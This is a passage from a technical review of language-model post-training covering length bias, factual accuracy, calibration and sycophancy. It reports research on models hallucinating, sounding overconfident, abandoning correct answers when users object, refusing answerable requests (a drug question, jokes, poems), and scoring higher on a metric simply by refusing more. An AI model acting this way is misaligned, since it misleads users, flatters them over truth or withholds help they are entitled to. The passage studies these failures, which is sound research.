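The model with shorter answers was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Its scores rose more steadily, and it finished ahead of the model that had scored higher after DPO. For the 7B model, the team suspects this was because answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, so a model that wasted fewer tokens could fit in more reasoning. When two final checkpoints had equal averages, the team gave more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help.

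The reinforcement learning objective can also favour longer answers. If training divides each answer's loss by its length, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 100 tokens. Olmo 3 instead divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token the same weight.

Another approach changes the reward during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The average answer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards to discourage unnecessary length raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. Because the length barely changed, a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the 15.6-point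 gain. During training, the answers first grew, then shrank once the scores had stabilised.

Equal lengths don't remove every shortcut from the data, however. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined delta-learning pairs, in which a larger model's answer is chosen over a smaller model's. In Qwen and Gemma pairs, length indicated which answer came from the larger model. In pairs from the 7B and 1B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, the chosen answer was longer only 47.7% of the time, and the median length difference was zero. Yet training on one OLMo 2 pairing with little length bias still gave disappointing results. The paper tentatively attributes this to formatting habits, such as bold type, which may let a model tell chosen answers from rejected ones without learning what makes them better.

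## Factuality: how each training stage changes the share of true claims

The claim-by-claim fact checking introduced earlier measures how each training stage changes a model's accuracy, but the results depend heavily on how much the model writes and how often it declines to answer.

### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the version of this method that most later studies use in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. FActScore is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over all answers. Human checking produced scores of 42.5% for a later version of InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Accuracy also fell towards the end of each biography, so longer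 answers tend to score worse.

The original FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, so ChatGPT's score omits the 14.2% of requests it declined. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a refusal as fully supported. If a model refuses five requests and answers five others with 60% of its claims supported, its score is $(5\times100+5\times60)/10=80\%$ under this definition and 60% under the original. A model can therefore raise this version of the score by refusing more often.

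Becker and colleagues also report a supported-claim rate, which pools the claims from all answers and ignores refusals. Both measures leave out claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. They also don't show how many true claims a model made, so the number of supported claims matters too.

### Llama 2 before and after tuning

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured both the base model and its tuned versions in *FLAME*. They prompted the base model, Llama 2 70B, with five example biographies. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, then applied DPO, using the fine-tuned (SFT) model to judge which answers followed instructions better.

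| Model | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (Meta's RLHF model) | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

The base model had the highest share of true claims, but the tuned models made more true claims in total. SFT added 5.8 true and 13.3 false claims per biography, and DPO added another 3.5 true and 8.2 false. At both stages, only about 30% of the extra claims were true.

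In the six-aspect comparison, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model above the base model for factuality, but GPT-4 had no evidence to check claims against and the base model had no examples to follow. The biography test fixes both problems but covers only one kind of request. Its example biographies may also have kept the base model's answers short, which would explain part of the base model's lead on that test.

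### Why SFT can teach a model to make things up

Demonstration answers teach a model how to reply, but they also contain facts it may not know. Suppose one says that an obscure footballer was born in 1961. A base model that has never seen this fact might give each of fifty plausible years a probability of about 2%, so the SFT loss on the year is $-\ln 0.02\approx3.9$. One example is unlikely to teach the model the date, but the model can still lower its loss by becoming more certain that a specific year comes next, rather than a vague phrase or an admission that it doesn't know. Over many such examples, it learns to supply specific details whether or not it can recall them.

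Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on Google's base model PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the sampling randomness. If the model never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

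The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best validation accuracy, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had caused almost no loss of accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and become worse at other questions. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

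A linear equation described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3K-8.3U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. With an even mix, learning only the known half gives 40.6%, and learning both halves gives 36.4%. The effects had the same signs but were smaller on kinds of questions absent from training. Learning where a place is located could thus make the model worse at naming a company's founder. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts, which is one way this can happen.

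The experiment used one model and very short answers, and it counted any loss of accuracy as hallucination. Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to add the missing facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model was up to 80% accurate on questions similar to its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

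Fine-tuning on more accurate demonstrations doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents, then fine-tuned it on each set separately. Retrieval raised the FActScore of the training biographies from 39.1 to 55.4, but the model fine-tuned on them scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 for the model fine-tuned on those written without retrieval.

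### Rewriting demonstrations to match the base model's knowledge

If unknown facts cause the harm, removing them from the demonstrations should help. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT and tested several versions on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant.

The main method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5 mini to split each demonstration into claims. The method keeps opinions and other claims that require no stored knowledge. For every other claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

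With Qwen3-4B-Base, 79.4% of the 39,853 tested claims counted as known, and 302 demonstrations became refusals. Because the test measures what the model can recall, the method can remove true claims. One demonstration correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The method deleted this claim because all ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined.

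The test is also sometimes wrong. Almost a fifth of the deleted claims had no contradicting answer, often because the questions did not elicit the relevant fact. In one case, GPT-5 mini replaced a sound answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal, although no claim had failed the test.

The team then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The first five rows below use the same prompts from Open Assistant.

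| Qwen 3 4B version | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported-claim rate | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| FLAME (the base model's own answers) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4% |
| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1% |
| The base model's own answers, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4% |
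| Standard SFT on Tülu 3 data | 1 | 2,689 | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3 Instruct (fully trained) | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% | 79.3% |

Recall Rewrite raised the supported-claim rate by 20 percentage points over standard SFT, close to the rate of the fully trained Instruct model. Training on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset didn't raise the rate, so more SFT data alone isn't enough.

Most of Recall Rewrite's gain in FActScore came from refusals. If the model had refused the same 252 requests and answered the rest only as accurately as standard SFT did on average, its score would have risen from 34% to about 67%. Refusals also raise the supported-claim rate indirectly, because the model skips people it would describe less accurately. Skipping those people accounts for about 12 points of the 20-point gain in that rate, and writing more accurate biographies accounts for about 8. On the 248 people both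 models wrote about, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, a rate of 48.5%, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, a rate of 56.3%.

Recall Rewrite mostly refused to describe people about whom standard SFT made largely false claims. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to describe, fewer than 40% of standard SFT's claims were true. When asked about the Danish archer Maja Jager, the standard SFT model described an invented Swedish pop singer, making 21 false claims and one true one. On WildHalu, a set of 500 less obscure subjects, Recall Rewrite raised the supported-claim rate from 76.6% to 84.2% and the number of refusals from 2 to 55.

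Lin, Gao and colleagues had more success with SFT on a base model's own answers. Using these answers for factual prompts raised Llama 2 70B's biography score from 44.7 to 49.5, but the same approach slightly lowered Qwen's. Qwen has only 4 billion parameters, so it probably makes more mistakes in its own answers, and SFT then teaches it to repeat them. When Becker and colleagues fact-checked the answers before SFT, Qwen's rate rose to 37.8%, and requesting longer drafts before the check raised it to 42.3%.

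### Changing only the share of known facts

Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, including the length of the demonstrations and how many of them are refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test. They kept the prompts and the numbers of ordinary answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed, and changed only which factual claims the ordinary answers contained.

| Known share of factual claims | Claims per demonstration | Biography refusals | Biography supported-claim rate | WildHalu supported-claim rate |
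|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

Training only on known facts clearly helped, but reducing the share of known facts from half to none made almost no difference. This doesn't fit the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues' equation predicts. This may be because a model learns to guess once unknown facts are common enough, so adding more has little further effect.

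The refusal counts support this explanation. The training data for all three models included the same 302 refusals. The model whose other demonstrations contained only known facts declined to write 214 biographies, while the one trained with half unknown facts declined 13. Examples of refusing evidently have little effect if the other examples teach the model to state things it can't recall. However, the test covers one base model and one dataset, and the demonstrations with more known facts also contained more claims.

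### Preference training can reward accuracy or detail

Preference training makes a model more accurate only if the preferred answers are more accurate in ways the model can learn. After ordinary DPO, Llama 2 70B won 72.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the SFT model, but its biographies were less accurate and about a fifth longer. On AlpacaEval's factual questions, however, DPO raised the FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6.

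To reward accuracy directly, Lin, Gao and colleagues fact-checked several answers to each factual prompt and made preference pairs from the most and least accurate ones. DPO on these pairs alone raised the SFT model's biography score from 44.7 to 47.1, but the resulting model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. Their full method, which started from the improved SFT model and used both these pairs and the ordinary ones, scored 47.9 and won 51.2% of comparisons with the same model. The base model still scored higher, at 53.1, but its biographies contained only 15.3 true claims each, compared with 25.9 for the full method.

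Both answers in a factuality preference pair need to come from what the model already knows. In the 7B trial, DPO scored 41.6 when trained on pairs of the model's own answers and 23.5 when the preferred answers came from the model with retrieved documents. Those preferred answers were more accurate, but they differed from the rejected ones in containing information the model didn't have without the documents, so training probably taught it to imitate their detail.

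Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a model to answer questions from supplied passages, so their task tested whether it kept to a source. Annotators marked irrelevant text, unsupported facts and missing information, rather than only choosing between whole answers. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The factuality reward model gave every sentence +1 or −1.

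That reward model classified 74.9% of the SFT model's sentences as free of factual errors. Ordinary RLHF on overall preferences raised the share to 78.1%, and RLHF with the more specific rewards raised it to 81.6%. Scoring a model with the reward it was trained on favors that model, but human checkers also found that both kinds of RLHF reduced factual errors, and that the specific rewards reduced them more. Removing the factuality reward while keeping the other two lowered the share on a development set from 82.5% to 64.0%, below the SFT model's 73.5%.

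Longer answers were more accurate in this experiment, the opposite of what happened with Llama 2 biographies. Changing the reward weights made the answers almost 50% longer and raised the error-free share from 76.0% to 86.0%. The extra text came from the supplied passages, whereas extra detail in a biography has to come from what the model learned in training. But supplying a source isn't enough by itself, since InstructGPT's preference training increased invented content compared with SFT.

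### Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR

Becker and colleagues ran the same tests on the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. For comparison, they trained its base model on Open Assistant with and without Recall Rewrite.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported-claim rate | FActScore | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Supported-claim rate | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
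| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7% | 7 | 6,939 | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3% | 25 | 7,566 | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| RLVR (final) | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4% | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Open Assistant SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2% | 6 | 7,830 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6% | 40 | 6,730 | 82.7% | 82.5% |

After DPO, the model declined 200 of the 500 biography requests but made more true claims in total. Based on the table, its false claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200, and then to about 4,500 after RLVR. The model may have learned this caution from the preferred answers in the DPO data, many of which a stronger model had written.

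On WildHalu, where the model rarely refused, DPO added about 630 true claims and 340 false ones, and the supported-claim rate fell slightly. DPO's improvement therefore appears mainly where the model learned to decline. RLVR recovered the lost accuracy on WildHalu but lowered the model's PopQA score. Recall Rewrite with SFT alone had the highest supported-claim rate on WildHalu, but RLVR did better on biographies.

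### Hallucination in reasoning-trained models

Large-scale reasoning training usually includes RLVR on maths and coding problems, and several studies have examined its effect on factual accuracy. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reasoning models gave more false answers on three tests. HalluQA is a Chinese-language counterpart to TruthfulQA, and in the HaluEval task the model must choose the correct answer from two. Higher scores in the table are better.

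| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The drop from V3 to R1 is substantial, but the Qwen result is hard to interpret. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so with a HaluEval score of 11.6%, the model seems to have often given no usable choice. Some of the responses scored as hallucinations may therefore be failures to finish or follow the required format. The OpenAI pair, which appears only in Li and Ng's later results, improved on all three tests.

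Li and Ng blame false statements on rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, its wrong attempts give no training signal, and the standard deviation of the update is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its average size. This ratio is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$, so learning is unstable on hard questions. Li and Ng also argue that the model must keep its answers varied to find the rare correct ones, and that it can get stuck on a confident wrong answer. These arguments explain why training might go badly, but not why it must produce false statements. A simpler problem is that a wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn zero, so the model is not penalized for guessing.

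They then added a reward for each reasoning sentence, +1 if the supplied evidence supports it and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval, and it also improved at maths. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise accuracy when the reward includes factual support.

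Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a different conclusion with SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which ask for short facts from memory. They separated reasoning models by training method:

| Reasoning training | Example | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
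| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| SFT on another model's reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with only one stage often repeated the same flawed reasoning, and those trained only with reinforcement learning sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

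The two studies disagree even about DeepSeek-R1, which did worse than V3 on Li and Ng's tests and better on Yao and colleagues' tests. These results can both be true, because reasoning may help a model find a stored fact while making it more likely to accept a false one. Yao and colleagues also report only accuracy, which can rise even as false answers increase. A hypothetical model that attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 24 right gives 26 false answers. One that attempts 90 and gets 28 right has higher accuracy, 28% compared with 24%, but gives 62 false answers.

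Work from 2026 hasn't settled the disagreement. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, presents both studies and calls the question debated. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also calls the effect of ordinary RLHF on hallucination debated.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that recalling related facts while reasoning can help a model reach the right answer. But on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of reasoning traces without a detected false fact led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with one. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the gap alone doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers.

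*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that further training can also make a model memorize false statements from its own reasoning. On 39 questions that offered both the truth and the model's earlier false statement, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while it chose the false statement 8 times before and 14 times after. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewarding only final answers can also reinforce false statements made on the way to a correct answer.

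### Accuracy against coverage

A cautious model makes fewer false claims and usually fewer true ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose every true claim is worth 1 point and every false one costs $c$ points. In the Qwen biographies, standard SFT produced 5,061 true claims and about 9,000 false ones, while Recall Rewrite produced 2,561 and about 2,000. Recall Rewrite comes out ahead when

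$$2{,}561-2{,}000c>5{,}061-9{,}000c$$

which means when $c$ is above about 0.36. On WildHalu, where standard SFT was already right more than three-quarters of the time, the same calculation puts the threshold near 1.5. Caution therefore pays off easily on obscure people, but on more familiar subjects only if a false claim does more harm than a true one does good. Qwen 3 Instruct beat standard SFT on both tests whatever the value of $c$, because it made more true claims and fewer false ones. Its training differed in many ways, so it doesn't show which stage made this possible.

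Gekhman and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with short answers. When they replaced the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know", its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%.

A model can also decline requests it could have handled. On questions about invented concepts, Recall Rewrite declined 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 43.9% for standard SFT, but a larger share of its refusals were on answerable questions. It refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although standard SFT had made 21 claims about the drug, all true. It also declined 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, which need little factual knowledge.

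Developers can adjust this caution by changing the number of refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals from 302 to 100, the Recall Rewrite model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. The share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, still above standard SFT's 36.0%, while the number of true claims rose only from 2,561 to 2,989.

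## Confidence and agreement with the user

A false claim does less harm if the reader can tell that it might be wrong. A tuned model can hide this by sounding surer than its accuracy justifies, or by abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, which makes the user's mistake look true. Pairwise ratings rarely catch either problem, because picking the better of two answers doesn't show how often the model is right when it sounds sure, or what it would do if the rater objected.

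### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of confidence: the probability a model gives to its answer tokens, the number it writes when asked how confident it is, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One kind can be well calibrated when another is not. Users see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't help them directly.

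The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
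|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The model is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and the ECE counts both as errors.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. This model is right 65% of the time, so assigning 65% confidence to every answer would bring its ECE to zero. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), would worsen from 0.224 to 0.228. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers.

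Developers seldom publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. There is therefore much less evidence about how each training stage affects calibration than about win rates.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on the choice is $-(0.6\ln0.7+0.4\ln0.3)\approx0.696$. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so it should remove such an obvious mismatch.

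Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of the argument. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply all their probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything still sums to one. At $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at the rate

$$\left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|=\big|\hat p(A)-p(A)\big|$$

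where $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives to those texts and $p(A)$ is how often they really occur. If the two differ, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss, so the model has not finished learning. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small gap.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model calibrated in this way must still make some false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work them out.

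A reward gives the model no comparable reason to match its confidence to its accuracy. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and a right answer earns one point. A model that chooses A with probability $p$ earns $0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$ points on average. This is highest at $p=1$, where the model gives answer A with 100% confidence but is right 60% of the time.

The KL penalty only partly prevents this, because a small difference in reward can still produce near certainty when the penalty is weak, as the section on helpfulness showed. If A is right 60% of the time and the reference model gives it 60%, the ideal RLHF model with $\beta=0.1$ gives it 92%. A preference-trained model could still be calibrated, but its objective doesn't push it toward calibration.

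Benchmarks add to the problem when they give no credit for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues found was true of nine out of ten popular ones. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with confidence $p$ then earns $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average by answering, which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is less than 90% confident loses points on average by guessing.

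### Where models lose their calibration

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The charts don't show what SFT alone did. To examine that, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared the base model Mistral-7B with two Zephyr models made from it, one by SFT alone and the other by SFT and DPO.

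Confidence was measured by having a model answer each question 50 times, with five examples in the prompt. Another language model or a simple program then grouped answers that had the same meaning, whatever their wording. The model's confidence in an answer was the share of responses in that group, so if 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, its confidence in Paris was 70%. The questions came from two collections of maths problems and two of factual questions.

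The DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT models did better, as the argument about loss predicts. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The DPO loss lacks this property. However, the evidence comes from a single model lineage, and the argument applies only to data like the training data and assumes that training stops before the loss on unseen examples starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models well past that point because human ratings kept improving, so the argument doesn't show that those models are well calibrated.

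Nakkiran and colleagues also tested many other base and tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident, because the most common final answer was usually right even when it made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. The researchers think this happens because a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. On a hard maths problem, it can't do this until it has worked through the steps. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence.

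Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, blame "instruction tuning" instead. They compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They also ran each tuned model without its chat template to separate the effects of training and format. The figures below are averages over the six models.

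| Version | Accuracy | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 |
| Tuned, without the chat template | 71.8% | 19.3 |
| Tuned, with the chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 |

Training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1, and the chat template added another 2.7 to the error. The increase in error varied greatly between models. Without the template, the error rose from 5.7 to 8.0 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 38.4 for Gemma 3 4B. With the template, Gemma was right 58.1% of the time and had an error of 42.1, about what it would be if Gemma gave every answer with complete confidence.

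The two studies do not necessarily disagree about SFT. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "instruction-tuned" to mean "post-trained", which they say usually covers both SFT and RLHF, and they tested finished releases. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all training after the base model. Preference training could have caused most of the damage, but they had no SFT checkpoints to confirm this. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that named instruction tuning and machine-written training data among the main causes, so SFT may be harmful in some recipes.

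One possible mechanism they cite comes from Leng and colleagues, who found in 2025 that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are correct. PPO then trains the language model to express that confidence. A reward model could learn to favor confidence from raters who prefer clear answers.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't fix poor calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the models give a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average error was 39 points for base models and 61 for tuned models with the chat template. So although base models' token probabilities are calibrated, their stated confidence is not.

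Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced the calibration error, partly because three of the four options in the test are always wrong, so anything that makes an overconfident model less sure of all four will improve its calibration.

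### Giving in when the user objects

A tuned model that is confident in an answer won't necessarily keep it when the user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested models for sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. In each two-turn conversation, a model first answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The user then objected with one of 11 messages, which ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand to admit the mistake and gave no checkable evidence.

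They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so any changed answer was wrong. They also tried six messages that named a wrong option. The table shows how often each model changed its correct answer. "Contrast pairs" are the delta-learning pairs described earlier, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

| Model | User objects | User names a wrong option |
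|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR (final) | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B SFT, then DPO on contrast pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same, with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, RLVR (final) | 5.3% | 65.7% |
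| Tülu 3 8B SFT, then DPO on contrast pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

DPO made Olmo 3 give in two and a half times as often to an objection that offered no argument, and RLVR left the rate about the same. Further SFT on the chosen answers from the DPO data raised the rate by 8.8 points, compared with 19.1 for DPO. In the official Tülu 3 models, the rate fell slightly at each stage, so preference training doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with contrast pairs, the rate more than doubled, so the difference comes largely from the data.

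The second column shows that the Olmo 3 SFT model already gave in almost every time the user named a wrong option, so DPO had little to add there. DPO therefore made an existing weakness easier to trigger, so that a vague objection was enough. Blank and colleagues tested no base model, so their results can't show how much of the weakness SFT introduced.

They attribute the rise to a difference between the two models that wrote the preference data. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of bare objections, and Qwen3 0.6B to only 0.6%. DPO teaches the trained model any consistent difference between the two, including this one. The trained model gave in to 38.1%, far more than Qwen3 32B, because DPO pushes along the difference without setting a target level. Across 15 pairs of data-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained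 models' rates.

Larger models aren't always more sycophantic. In the OLMo 2 family, the 7B model gave in more often than the 32B model. Training Olmo 3 to prefer the 32B model's answers over the 7B model's left its sycophancy rate at 11.9%, slightly below its SFT rate, while the reverse preference raised it to 17.9%. These results are better explained by Olmo 3 picking up the preferred model's sycophancy than by the idea that learning from any stronger model makes a model compliant.

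The preference data did not obviously reward giving in to the user, and a developer who read through it for flattery would probably have found nothing wrong. Only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples of a user correcting a fact. A model judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false view, that answer was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the effect, which grew with the amount of data, from 14.3% after 10,000 random contrast pairs to 33.0% after 100,000.

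Ordinary human feedback may produce sycophancy more directly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that most earlier evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy was observational and didn't separate possible causes. The Olmo 3 experiments separate some of these causes, but only for preference data written by models.

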